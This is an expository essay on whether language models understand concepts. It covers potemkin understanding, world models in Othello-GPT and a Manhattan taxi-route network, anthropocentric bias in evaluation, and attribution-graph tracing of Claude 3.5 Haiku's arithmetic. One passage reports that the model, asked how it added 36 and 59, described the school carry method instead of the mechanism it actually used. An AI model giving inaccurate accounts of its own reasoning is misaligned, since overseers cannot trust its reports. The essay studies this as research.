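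Wrong pictures of the right kind remained the hardest case. After the special training, Qwen2.5-VL-7B almost never answered questions about a blank picture, but it still gave unsupported answers to 24% of questions paired with these wrong pictures. This could happen in a hospital if someone attached one patient's X-ray to a question about another patient. Software that only checks whether a file has arrived would not catch the mistake.

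## Explaining a concept correctly and failing to apply it

When the small text-only model answered questions about X-rays it had never seen, its explanations sometimes read just like the reference explanations. People find an explanation reassuring because someone who can explain a rule can usually follow it, but this is less true of language models.

In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Weeks and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, what an ABAB rhyme scheme is. It correctly answered that the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. They then gave it a four-line poem whose first line ended in "out" and whose third line was "Lies a lonely cat, sitting ___". GPT-4o filled the blank with "soft". When they asked whether "out" rhymes with "soft", it correctly answered no.

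Mancoridis and colleagues argue that no person would give this combination of answers. They call such failures potemkins, after the fake villages that the Russian minister Grigory Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great.

### Why a short exam works for people

A teacher can find out whether a student understands leap years by asking a few questions, because people get leap years wrong in only a few ways. Mancoridis and colleagues give the example of someone who thinks the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables instead of seven. Every haiku that person writes will contain the same mistake, so one or two will reveal it.

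To make this exact, they let X be the set of all strings of text relevant to a concept, including possible definitions and possible examples. An interpretation of the concept is a function

f: X → {0, 1},

which gives 1 to the strings it counts as valid and 0 to the others. Only one interpretation, f\*, is correct. F_h is the set of interpretations that people might have, and F_l is the set that language models might have. The argument then has five steps:

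1. Nobody can check whether f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in X.
2. People misunderstand a concept in only a few ways, so F_h is small.
3. Examiners can therefore find a small set of questions, S, such that every mistaken interpretation in F_h gets at least one of them wrong.
4. A person who answers all of S correctly must have the correct interpretation.
5. A model's interpretation may lie outside F_h, so a model that answers all of S correctly may still have the wrong one.

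Mancoridis and colleagues call S a keystone set if it does this and every question in it is needed. A model has potemkin understanding if it agrees with f\* on the whole keystone set but f ≠ f\*. Any x on which such a model disagrees with f\* is a potemkin.

Leap years can illustrate the definitions. A year is a leap year if it is divisible by 4, except that century years must be divisible by 400. Suppose people make only two mistakes about this, and an imaginary model makes a different one:

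| Interpretation of "leap year" | Is 1900 a leap year? | Is 2000 a leap year? | Is 2036 a leap year? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | No | Yes | Yes |
| A person who thinks every fourth year is one | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A person who thinks century years never are | No | No | Yes |
| The model | No | Yes | No |

The questions about 1900 and 2000 form a keystone set because each detects a different one of the two human mistakes. The model answers both correctly but gets 2036 wrong, so 2036 is a potemkin. An examiner would have no reason to ask about 2036, because no person gets it wrong. A well-designed exam for people therefore tends to leave out the questions that would reveal the model's errors.

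Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that keystone sets are valid tests for models if models can misunderstand a concept in the same ways people do (F_l = F_h). The tests would also be valid if models had fewer misunderstandings than people, as long as they had no new ones. The definition of understanding is very strict. A single wrong answer anywhere in X makes f differ from f\*, so a poet who once miscounts the syllables in a haiku would not count as understanding what a haiku is.

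### Three ways to use a concept

Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models from 2024 and early 2025 on 32 concepts. Twelve were literary techniques, such as the haiku and the slant rhyme (a near rhyme). Nine came from game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choices, and eleven were psychological biases, such as the sunk cost fallacy. A correct definition served as the keystone. The models then had to use each concept in three ways:

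- **Classifying:** saying whether something is an example of the concept. For literary techniques and game theory, the models saw five true and five false examples of each concept. For biases, they read 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting.
- **Generating:** producing an example under extra constraints, such as an analogy about friendship that uses dialogue and includes the word "gravity".
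- **Editing:** changing something so that it becomes an example or stops being one, such as by filling a gap in a haiku.

The researchers themselves graded the definitions and judged 94.2% correct. The next table shows how often each model failed to use concepts that it had defined correctly. The researchers doubled the error rates in the classification column, but not in the other two, because guessing would get half the classification questions right. A classification rate of 1 therefore means "no better than chance".

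| Model | Published classification rate | Actual classification errors | Generation errors | Editing errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 0.57 | 28.5% | 43% | 36% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.49 | 24.5% | 23% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 0.53 | 26.5% | 38% | 35% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.54 | 27% | 41% | 43% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.57 | 28.5% | 38% | 36% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.47 | 23.5% | 39% | 52% |
| Qwen2-VL | 0.66 | 33% | 62% | 52% |
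| Overall | 0.55 | 27.5% | 40% | 40% |

The conference version of the paper gives 0.44 as the overall classification rate, which must be a mistake because every model's own rate is higher.

A LessWrong post, *Let's look at another "LLMs lack true understanding" paper*, argues that doubling inflates the numbers and makes them harder to interpret. A reader could easily take 0.55 to mean that the models got most of the classification questions wrong, when they got nearly three quarters right. But the post also wrongly halves the generation and editing rates, reporting 20% for each instead of 40%. Even without the doubling, the error rates are high for models that had just defined the concepts correctly.

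They also varied a lot by subject. Every game that Gemini 2.0 and Qwen2-VL constructed broke the requirements, whereas Claude 3.5 made no mistakes in generating or editing examples of psychological biases. These extremes are based on about ten responses each, because the researchers collected only one generated example per model for each concept.

### Whether the models agree with themselves

A model that misuses "slant rhyme" might have a mistaken but consistent idea of what one is, or no consistent idea at all. To find out which, Mancoridis and colleagues asked nine models for five examples and five non-examples of each concept. The nine included two additions, o1-mini and o3-mini, which are OpenAI models that reason step by step before answering. In a separate request, the researchers showed each model what it had produced and asked whether it was an example of the concept.

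The researchers doubled these scores too. Without the doubling, the models contradicted themselves in 11% of cases overall. GPT-4o did so in 32% of cases and Claude 3.5 in about 31%, but none of the other seven reached 10%, and o3-mini was at only 1.5%. Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that the models' ideas of the concepts are incoherent. That conclusion fits GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 much better than Qwen2-VL. Qwen2-VL made the most classification and generation errors but contradicted itself in only 6.5% of cases, so its errors look more like consistent mistakes.

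The contradictions also make the formal definition harder to apply, because an interpretation f gives each string one answer. A model that offers a pair of words as a slant rhyme and then denies that the pair is a slant rhyme has no single f to compare with f\*.

The researchers also devised an automatic test that needs no expert labels. It starts from MMLU, a large multiple-choice benchmark that covers many subjects. Whenever a model answered a question correctly, they had it write five related questions, answer them, and grade its own answers. They also had it add a subtle error to each answer and grade the altered version, in case it marked every answer correct. A grade that differed from the expected one counted as a potemkin.

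In one case, Claude wrote a question about how two people were related. One person's father's grandfather was the brother of the other's mother's grandfather. Claude correctly answered that the two were third cousins, then marked its own answer as wrong.

Without the doubling, the models' grades differed from the expected ones 31% of the time, ranging from 18% for Claude 3.5 to 43% for Gemini 2.0. Mancoridis and colleagues call this a lower bound on the rate of potemkins. They reason that when a model rejects its own answer, either the answer or the grade is wrong, and that the test misses any wrong answer the model approves.

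But an unexpected grade may not be a potemkin. A model that tries to introduce a subtle error may fail, and the test then counts a grade of "correct" as a failure even though it is right. Teachers also overlook subtle errors in their students' work, so people make this mistake too. The test is useful for measuring how often models are inconsistent, but it doesn't separate human-like lapses from other kinds.

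The two self-agreement tests also give very different results for the same models. According to the LessWrong post, step-by-step reasoning models gave contradictory answers less often on the 32 concepts but did no better on the automatic test. For o3-mini, the rates of self-contradiction were 1.5% on the concepts and 33% on the automatic test. One possible reason is that finding a subtle error in an answer is harder than recognising a slant rhyme.

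### Whether people do the same

The LessWrong post also disputes the claim about people. Students memorise definitions to pass exams, and plenty of people could probably define a haiku without being able to write one. If so, a correct definition does not prove understanding even in people, and a model that defines a haiku correctly and then writes a faulty one is not unusual.

Mancoridis and colleagues partly anticipated this. They accept that we might want to see a student use the quadratic formula a few times before concluding that the student understands it. In a further analysis, they therefore required up to four correct classifications as well as the definition, and counted a concept as "understood" only if the model then answered ten more questions about it correctly. The share of concepts that passed rose from 19% with the definition alone to 40% with all four classifications. But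 ten out of ten is a demanding standard. A model that answered 91% of such questions correctly, with independent errors, would meet it only 39% of the time.

A more serious gap is that no people took the test. The researchers offer examples of failures that, in their judgment, nobody who understood the concept would make. Some are convincing. GPT-4o correctly stated that any two sides of a triangle must add up to more than the third, but it could not give a possible third side for a triangle with sides of 7 and 2, where any number between 5 and 9 would have been correct.

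Other tasks are much less clear-cut. In one, models had to judge whether the writer of a Reddit post showed naive cynicism, the assumption that other people act from selfish motives. The correct answer was the majority answer from a panel of three psychologists. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2-VL disagreed with the panels on 41% of the bias questions, but we don't know how often a fourth psychologist would have disagreed.

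The LessWrong post, which is mostly critical, guesses that people would fail in this way less often than the models do. That seems likely, but the argument needs a stronger claim, because if people who can define a concept sometimes can't use it, people and models differ only in degree.

### Stating a rule and working under one

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle distinguished knowing that something is the case from knowing how to do something. A person can know that a sonnet has fourteen lines in a fixed metre and rhyme scheme without being able to write a decent one. The generation tasks made applying a concept harder by adding constraints unrelated to it.

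In game theory, an outcome is Pareto optimal if no player can do better without another doing worse. One prompt asked for a game with three options for each player, no repeated payoffs and a specified number of Pareto-optimal outcomes. A person could understand Pareto optimality and still need several attempts to construct such a game.

In the researchers' own results, DeepSeek-R1 misclassified only 9% of the game theory examples, but 63% of the games it constructed were wrong. For Gemini 2.0, the figures were 18% and 100%. Both models could usually recognise the concepts, so misunderstanding is unlikely to account for all the failed games.

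However, difficulty doesn't explain the failed rhyme well. GPT-4o had to supply only one word that rhymes with "out", English has many, and the model correctly classified "soft" as not rhyming.

### A rule that does not control the writing

Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, find the rhyme example striking but think "potemkin" is the wrong name for it. They point out that GPT-4o could both explain the rhyme scheme and recognise the error, so there was something behind the facade. In their account, a language model contains many mechanisms that work in parallel and differ in reliability, and its output depends on how their contributions combine. Different mechanisms may therefore explain the rule, check a rhyme and choose the next word.

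Queloz and Beckmann expect these abilities to come apart more often in language models than in people, and mention one model that misdescribed how it had added two numbers. They list several ways in which a model with a sound mechanism could still get an answer wrong:

- The mechanism may stay inactive.
- It may become active but work from a wrong version of the problem.
- Less reliable mechanisms may outweigh it.
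- The model may have too little room for computation before it has to answer.

Other features of the poem may have outweighed the rule. "Soft" nearly rhymes with "frost" and "lost", which end the second and fourth lines, and it is a natural word to use about a cat. In the triangle question, the prompt limited GPT-4o to giving a number, so it could not write down a possible answer and check it first.

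These explanations are guesses, because nobody has reported examining GPT-4o's internal workings as it filled the blank. Queloz and Beckmann themselves say in their reply that we can't tell from its answers whether a suitable mechanism was missing, inactive, misapplied or outweighed.

The evidence is better for other tasks. Queloz and Beckmann describe a study by Rai and colleagues of language models that made mistakes in balancing brackets. When the researchers strengthened the models' reliable mechanisms, accuracy rose from about zero to nearly 100%, so the models had already contained a way to do the task. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) used probes to read from models' internal activity whether they needed an outside tool for a question. Most errors arose later, when the models had to turn this information into a decision to use the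 tool. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) reports that models in strategic games often failed to act well on accurate beliefs, including beliefs they had stated.

If Queloz and Beckmann are right about the rhyme, GPT-4o partly understood the ABAB scheme but did not reliably apply it when writing. This would not be human-like understanding, since the model failed where a person probably would not. But sceptics would need more than this failure to show that the model understood nothing about rhyme.

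The user gets a bad poem in either case, but the remedy may differ. Asking the model to check the poem might help if it can recognise a bad rhyme, but not if it has no grasp of rhyme. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes a related problem, in which a model writes out a correct algorithm but makes mistakes when following the steps. Developers can avoid this by having ordinary software run the algorithm. The combined system then performs well, although the language model still can't carry out the procedure it described.

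### Later models

No one appears to have published a repeat of the potemkin tests on models from 2026, so the error rates are weak evidence about current systems. A repeat would also need new examples, because the originals are public and may be in later models' training data.

Related studies suggest that the gap persists but varies widely. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) examines theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people know, believe or want. A model might correctly say that a shopper doesn't know the milk in a sealed carton is sour, yet predict that she will put it back on the shelf. On SimpleToM, a benchmark with questions like this, a Llama model identified the mental state 99.4% of the time but correctly answered only 27.5% of the questions that required applying it. The gap was at least 21 percentage points for every model tested.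 On another benchmark it was never more than 8.5 points, and on a third, one model did better on the applied questions. Changing how the models worked through the questions closed part of the gap, which suggests that they had not lacked the ability altogether.

*Scaffolding the Strategist* (2026) tested two small OpenAI models from 2025 on a game in which competing firms choose where to locate. GPT-4.1-mini described the right strategy in about 27% of cases but carried it out in only one of 135. GPT-5-mini, the newer model, described it about as often but carried it out in about 15% of cases. This suggests that a model's ability to apply a strategy can improve without its ability to describe it improving too.

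### Human exams as tests of models

Researchers often test models on exams written for people, such as medical exams and the AP exams that American school students take for university credit. Mancoridis and colleagues do not say that these scores are meaningless. A model that gets 95% on a random sample of AP questions should get about 95% on another such sample. But we also expect a person with that score to be able to do many things that were not on the exam, and for a model we need separate evidence of those abilities.

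They also say that the high rates of potemkins invalidate existing benchmarks as measures of understanding. This follows if a valid test must be conclusive, but a test can also provide weaker evidence. A model that defines a concept correctly might still be more likely to use it correctly than one that defines it incorrectly. Their data can hardly show whether this is true, because only about 13 of the 224 definitions were wrong.

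The argument is strongest for abilities that exam writers take for granted. A radiology exam does not test whether candidates would notice that an X-ray was missing, because any doctor would. The models that described pictures nobody had supplied lacked this kind of ability, and a high score on a medical benchmark did not reveal the problem.

To write a keystone set for models, examiners would have to know how models misunderstand things. Nobody has a complete list of these misunderstandings, and the list may change with each new model. Testers can still ask a model to define a concept, recognise it, use it and check the result, and then report the scores separately. AI researcher Melanie Mitchell and her colleagues argue that the usual practice of combining results into one figure hides where systems succeed and fail, according to Science News' *AI's understanding and reasoning skills can't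 be assessed by current tests*.

The best way to test whether a model can do a job is usually to have it do that job. A publisher that wants a model to find faulty rhymes should test it on poems with known faults, even if the model can define every rhyme scheme.

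## A model of Manhattan taxi routes

GPT-4o's failed rhyme could mean that it had no working idea of rhyme, or that it had one and did not use it. Finding out which is hard, partly because nobody can write down everything there is to know about rhyme. Researchers can check much more in a small artificial world whose rules they know completely. They train a network from scratch to predict the next symbol in sequences from this world, then test whether it has learned about the world itself and not only the sequences. The result matters for language models because developers train them to predict the next symbol too, and sceptics often argue that such training can teach only patterns in the symbols.

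### A board inside Othello-GPT

The best-known early case involves the board game Othello, in which two players place black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a network called Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was a list of the squares played, with each square coded as one of 60 arbitrary symbols. The network never received the rules or a picture of the board.

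Its top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time. To rule out memorisation, the researchers trained another network without the games that began with one opening move, a quarter of all possible games. That network's error rate was still only 0.02%.

Li and colleagues then used probes to read the board from the network's internal activity. Their best probe misclassified squares as black, white or empty only 1.7% of the time, compared with about 26% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network. They also altered the activity so that the probe read one disc as the opposite colour. The network's predictions changed to moves legal on the altered board, so it was using the board information.

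Linear probes, the simplest kind, got at least 20% of squares wrong in this experiment. Neel Nanda and colleagues explained why in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023). Othello-GPT records each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. Linear probes worked well once the researchers used them to classify discs as "mine" or "yours".

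Later work mostly supports the original finding. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) repeated the experiment with seven families of models and reported more direct evidence for an internal board. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes the network as first updating the board and then using it to compute the legal moves. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) argues that a probe's score means little without knowing how well one could predict the same thing from simple facts about the input alone. He rechecked four influential studies, including the Othello one, against such a baseline. Some of their claims held, but the input largely explained others.

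The AI researcher Andrew Ng took the Othello result as evidence that language models build world models and, with qualifications, that they understand the world. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) accepts this if "understanding" means using an internal representation within one domain. But a system can reason well with a map it already has and be unable to acquire another, so the Othello result does not show that the network could learn a different game as a person would.

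### Legal turns and an impossible map

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, ran a similar test with the streets of Manhattan. Their map had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence gave a starting point, a destination and a list of directions such as "N, NW, E". They trained networks on three kinds of route: shortest routes, shortest routes with random variation to imitate traffic, and random wandering.

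The networks did very well on ordinary trips. Nearly 100% of the turns they predicted were legal, meaning that a street led that way. The network trained on shortest routes gave the shortest possible route for 97% of the new pairs of points it was tested on.

The researchers then tried to draw the map implied by 6,400 trips from the network trained on random wandering. Their software kept the intersections in their true places and added a false street only when it could not explain a trip without one. The result looked little like Manhattan. It contained streets labelled northwest that ran east, and others that would have needed flyovers. For comparison, the researchers took correct trips and changed turns at random, at the same rate as the network's errors. The map drawn from those trips was much closer to the real one. They concluded that the network's errors were not just occasional slips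 in following a correct map.

### Two routes to the same corner

Most legal turns are easy to guess. A town might have four two-way streets, two running east–west and two north–south, which cross at four corners and go no further. A taxi can get from the southwest corner to the northeast corner by going east and then north, or north and then east. Either way, it can then go only south or west.

Suppose a network always predicts that the taxi will go back the way it just came. After "east, north" it predicts south, and after "north, east" it predicts west. Every turn it predicts in this town will be legal, so it would get a perfect score for legal turns without having a map.

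Vafa and colleagues therefore tested whether a network treats two routes to the same place alike. Let L(s) be the set of continuations that the network accepts after route s. A continuation counts as accepted if the network gives every turn in it a probability above 1%. If routes s₁ and s₂ lead to the same intersection, and the taxi has the same destination in both cases, then a network with the right map should have

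L(s₁) = L(s₂).

The network that always turns back fails because it accepts "south" after the first route but not after the second. The researchers call this the compression test, since a good map reduces many routes to a single position. Their distinction test compares routes that end in different places. From the southwest corner, a taxi that goes east can next go west, but one that goes north cannot, so a network with the right map should accept "west" only after "east".

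| Network trained on | Legal next turns | Compression test | Distinguishing continuations found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 100% | 10% | 20% |
| Shortest routes with variation | 100% | 5% | 24% |
| Random wandering | 100% | 50% | 100% |

The legal-turn scores are rounded, and no network was perfect. The network trained on random wandering could tell places apart but failed the compression test half the time.

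### Forced detours

To find out whether this mattered in practice, Vafa and colleagues forced the networks off their chosen routes. At each turn, with a fixed probability, they replaced the network's choice with another legal turn. The replacement was either random or the legal turn that the network considered least likely, and it always left a way to reach the destination. The table shows the share of trips that the networks still completed with valid directions:

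| Chance of a forced turn | Shortest routes, random detours | Shortest routes, least likely turns | Random wandering, random detours | Random wandering, least likely turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99% | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| 1% | 69% | 66% | 99% | 100% |
| 10% | 8% | 6% | 100% | 100% |
| 50% | 0% | 0% | 97% | 93% |
| 75% | 0% | 0% | 74% | 51% |

The drop at 1% is worse than it looks. The training routes in the shortest-routes set averaged about 38 turns, judging by the size of the set. If test trips were about as long, the chance of at least one forced turn was

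1 − 0.99³⁸ ≈ 32%.

The network's success rate fell by 30 percentage points, so a single detour was apparently enough to make almost any trip fail. The success rate of the network trained on random wandering hardly changed until detours made up half of all turns.

Vafa and colleagues found the same pattern in Othello. A network trained on random games kept playing almost perfectly after being forced to make moves it had not chosen, but one trained on championship games failed immediately. Expert games and shortest routes are good examples of what to do, but they leave out most of the situations that can arise.

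### The map in the network's activity

Vafa and colleagues drew their conclusions mainly from the networks' outputs. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the internals of TaxiGPT, their name for the network trained on random wandering, and found an accurate map.

The researchers first averaged the network's activity over many visits to each intersection to get its typical pattern. They then compared these patterns with the activity during new trips, and could identify the taxi's position at least 90% of the time for 99.6% of the intersections. The network's activity also reflected the streets connecting the intersections. When the researchers inserted the pattern for one intersection and gave the network a turn to make, the pattern for the correct next intersection usually grew more than any other.

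The researchers also tested whether the network used these patterns. In one experiment, the taxi was one turn from its destination. They replaced the pattern for its actual position with the pattern for another intersection, also one turn from the destination but in a different direction. In 93% of 200 trials, the network chose the turn that would have been right at the new position. It never did so without the change, and only 8% of the time when the researchers used patterns for random intersections.

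The network separately tracked the direction to its destination. In one test, removing this information reduced the success rate on the longest trips from 94% to 23%, although more than 99% of the turns were still legal.

The outputs suggested an impossible map because TaxiGPT has to fit more than 4,500 intersection patterns into a fairly small part of its activity, so the patterns overlap. This is usually harmless because the signal for the taxi's actual position is much stronger than the others. When that signal weakens, the pattern for another intersection can take over, and the network may then output a turn that is legal there but not at the taxi's actual position. Many of these mix-ups still produce a legal turn, because the patterns that overlap most tend to belong to intersections with the same legal turns.

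The signal was weakest when the taxi had already made at least 60 turns and still had at least 20 to go. This situation was very rare in training, where trips typically started nine turns from the destination. The trips used to draw the map typically started 32 turns away. In the researchers' rerun of those trips, only 5.4% of positions fit this description, but they accounted for 57.4% of the trips that ended in an illegal turn. This also weakens the comparison with randomly altered trips, which rules out randomly scattered errors but not a failure to track position on long trips.

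The reanalysis also casts doubt on the compression test. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of routes, 94 of which failed. In every pair, the network's activity encoded the same, correct intersection after both routes. When they moved only the destination further away, the score fell from 98% to 17%. TaxiGPT evidently represented the two routes as leading to the same place and made its errors later, so the test had mostly measured how difficult the rest of the trip was.

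Vafa and colleagues also gave GPT-4 and seven other language models puzzles about how three people were seated. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single answer but scored only 21% on a version of the compression test that compared different sets of clues with the same implications. The researchers did not look inside these models, so the low scores could reflect either a poor grasp of the seating or trouble using it.

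### How far the reanalysis goes

If a weak position signal causes the errors, strengthening it should prevent them. Beckmann and colleagues added the pattern for the correct intersection after every turn. The share of long trips with an illegal turn fell from 8.5% to 2.7%, removing about two thirds of those failures. Success on the hardest detour test rose only from 63.1% to 71.9%. (Vafa and colleagues had reported 51% on that test.) The weak signal is clearly part of the explanation, but about three quarters of the detour failures remained even when the network received its correct position after every turn.

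The favorable result for TaxiGPT does not extend to the two networks trained on shortest routes. Using the same method, Beckmann and colleagues could reliably read only 12.7% of the intersections in one and 17.1% in the other. Vafa and colleagues' probe had identified the current intersection more than 90% of the time in both, so the low figures may partly reflect the method. But these networks also did badly on detours. The simplest explanation is that they never learned a full map, so Vafa and colleagues' conclusion still looks right for them.

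Beckmann and Queloz, two of the reanalysis's three authors, have a stake in its result. Their paper *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) had already presented Othello-GPT as an example of an internal model of the outside world. In their later work on "polyphonic" understanding, they use TaxiGPT to support their view that whether a model understands depends on how it is organised inside. They call its failures "misrecruitment", meaning the network has a sound map but applies it to the wrong place. One can accept the experiments without accepting that view, and the strongest evidence, that changing the position altered the next turn, does not depend on it.

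The two teams also use different standards. Vafa and colleagues judge a network by its outputs, so it has learned the map only if it accepts every legal route and no illegal one. TaxiGPT does not meet this standard, regardless of what it represents internally. Beckmann and colleagues ask whether the network represents the streets and uses that representation, and they find that it does. Their result shows that a network's mistakes do not prove it lacks the relevant knowledge.

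For a passenger who only wants to reach an address, a perfect map that the driver misreads on long trips may be no better than a poor map. The distinction matters more to the developer, because a network that lacks a map needs different training data, such as random routes instead of shortest ones, while TaxiGPT might need only practice on longer trips.

The network trained on shortest routes also shows how the need for understanding depends on the task. It gave nearly perfect directions when nothing unexpected happened, apparently without a full map. But to get a passenger around a closed street, it would need a full map or something equally good.

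### Anthropocentric bias

Researchers are used to asking whether a model succeeded for the wrong reason, but *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2026) argues that they less often ask whether it failed for the wrong reason. The paper defines anthropocentric bias as judging models by human standards without good grounds, and refusing to recognise abilities that differ from ours. Van Duijn and colleagues compare it to what the primatologist Frans de Waal called "anthropodenial", the opposite of seeing human traits everywhere.

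One form of the bias is to assume that a failure always means the ability is missing. Millière and Rathkopf call this auxiliary oversight, because it overlooks other ("auxiliary") causes, such as an extra demand made by the test. To test grammar, researchers can ask a model whether "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied" is the better sentence, or they can check to which one the model assigns a higher probability. The second method often gives better results, because a model can be sensitive to grammar without being good at answering questions about it.

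Comparisons with people can be unfair in a similar way. In one study, people did better than language models at matching verbs to their subjects in complicated sentences. But only the people had received instructions, practice and feedback. When another researcher gave models a few examples first, the models did as well as the people or better.

A model may also have too little computation to reach the answer. Millière and Rathkopf describe a model that had to fill the gap in a sentence about making lamps by putting glow sticks in jars. The writer had to get larger jars "because the ____ were too big". The model preferred "jars" when it had only a few internal steps, but chose "glow sticks" when it had more.

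The other form of the bias, mechanistic chauvinism, is to discount a model's success because people do not use the same method. Suppose a network adds numbers by a procedure unlike any taught in school. If the procedure works for any numbers, Millière and Rathkopf see no reason to deny that the network can add. They would deny that a network can add if it had only memorised a table of sums, as LOOK-UP did with falling objects, because they judge a method by how general and flexible it is. Othello-GPT's use of "mine" and "yours" is a mild example of an unexpected method, and researchers who looked only for black and white nearly missed how simple it was.

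Millière and Rathkopf accept human thought as a starting point for judging models, but not as a requirement. One could argue that it is the right standard because people are the only clear example we have of thinking with language, and models learn from text people wrote. But if we define an ability partly by how the human brain carries it out, no computer could have it, and no experiment would be relevant.

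The opposite danger is that a model's defenders can blame any failure on something else. When language models did badly on letter puzzles with a rearranged alphabet, some researchers replied that the puzzles required counting, which the models were bad at, and so did not show that the models were bad at analogies. Such a reply needs evidence that the suggested cause produced the failure. Millière and Rathkopf think the most direct way to get this evidence is to look inside the model. They add that researchers may read human ideas into patterns that the model hardly uses. The Othello and taxi researchers therefore changed the patterns and checked the effect on the output.

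Millière and Rathkopf also suggest that a cause of failure is auxiliary if it lies outside the parts of the system that explain its normal successes. By this standard, failures caused by TaxiGPT's weak position signal count against the network's ability to navigate, because it relies on that signal whenever it completes an ordinary trip, but not against its knowledge of the streets.

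## A sum and a diagnosis traced inside a language model

The Othello and taxi researchers knew what to look for inside their networks because they had a board and a street map for comparison. Researchers have no such reference for a language model trained on text about almost everything. The model may also have several ways to reach an answer, and a correct answer does not show which one it used. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic traced how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku reached particular answers.

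### Making an attribution graph

Most neurons in a language model respond to many unrelated things, so a list of the active ones explains very little. A companion paper, *Circuit Tracing* (2025), introduced a method that gets around this by producing an attribution graph, a diagram of which internal steps led to an answer. It works like this:

1. Train a second network to imitate the neurons of the first, using units of which only a few are active at a time. Many of these units respond to one recognisable thing, such as Texas. The researchers call them features, and used 30 million of them.
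2. Run the prompt through this replacement. Where its activity differs from the original model's, add a correction. Nobody can interpret the corrections, but they show how much the replacement has missed.
3. Calculate how much each active feature contributes to each later feature and to the answer.
4. Remove the features and connections that contribute little. Group the remaining features by meaning and give each group a label.
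5. Return to the original model, suppress one of the groups, and see whether the answer changes as the graph predicts.

Without the last step, the graph would only describe the replacement.

In a simple example, the model completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for naming a capital to produce "Austin". The researchers then suppressed the Texas features and activated features for California, which they had found using a similar prompt about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento", which a memorised sentence about Dallas could not explain. The graph also contained a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so the model was using a shortcut alongside the two-step route.

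### Adding 36 and 59

At school, people learn to add 36 and 59 by adding 6 and 9, writing down the 5, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. Claude 3.5 Haiku instead used two paths at once. One added something near 36 to something near 60 and estimated a sum near 92. The other used only the last digits, 6 and 9, to work out that the sum ends in 5. Together, the two paths gave 95.

Some arithmetic that the paper leaves out shows why an estimate that is three too low does no harm. Let s be the true sum and e the estimate. If the last digit is right, the only possible answers are

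…, s − 10, s, s + 10, …

and s is the closest of these to e whenever |e − s| < 5. So an estimate of 92 leads to 95, but an estimate of 89 would have led to 85. The network combines probabilities instead of picking the closest number, but the same limit should roughly apply.

Neither path could add on its own, but together they work as well as the school method if the estimate is close enough. The procedure is sound, and marking it down for not being entirely human-like would be anthropocentric bias. It also partly resembles human arithmetic, since people memorise the sums of single digits too. Tracing one sum can't show how often the estimate is close enough, so researchers still need to measure the model's performance on many sums.

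The researchers found that the model also used part of this mechanism in text that contained no explicit sum. The feature for adding a 6 and a 9 was active when the model was about to predict the year in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Adding the volume number to 1959, the year before the journal began, gives 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for adding a 9 and a 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. The original feature was also active in a table of astronomical observations, where a period of about 39 minutes had started at minute 6 and would end at minute 45. A model that had only memorised "36 + 59 = 95" would not have used the feature in either case.

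Lindsey and colleagues then asked the model how it had got 95. It replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. The researchers traced the answer 95 again in this longer conversation and found the same features as before. The model had described a correct method for adding 36 and 59, but not the one it had used.

The researchers suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, but learned to add as training adjusted its weights. Its explanation may therefore not match its method. People can't report how they recognise a face either, but they usually know when they are carrying a one in a sum.

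### Months as ordinary numbers

In Llama-3.1-8B, an openly available model from Meta, the activity patterns for the twelve months lie roughly on a circle. The model could therefore work out which month is eight months after June by moving eight places around the circle. Small networks trained only on this kind of wrap-around addition do something similar by treating numbers as angles and adding them.

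Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) expected Llama to do the same, but found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that it uses ordinary addition. June is month 6, so the model computes

8 + 6 = 14,

and later layers turn 14 into February, the second month, since 14 − 12 = 2. The model uses the same adder for weekdays, hours and plain sums.

The best evidence comes from experiments in which the researchers gave the model the sum 6 + 8, copied the part of its activity that contained the result, and inserted it into an unrelated question about months. The model should then answer "February". This worked about as often as the model answers such questions correctly on its own. The researchers also did the reverse, inserting activity from questions about months into plain sums. The model never answered with a month, and it gave the predicted number in just over 60% of cases, including those in which it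 added 100, such as 114 instead of 14. It also gave different numbers for questions with the same answer. For example, the model still distinguished 9 from 21 at this stage, although both lead to September.

Most of the adding in the relevant layer depends on only 28 neurons. When the researchers switched them off, the model's accuracy on plain sums fell from 95% to 24%. When they switched off all the other neurons of this type in the layer instead, accuracy fell only to 86%.

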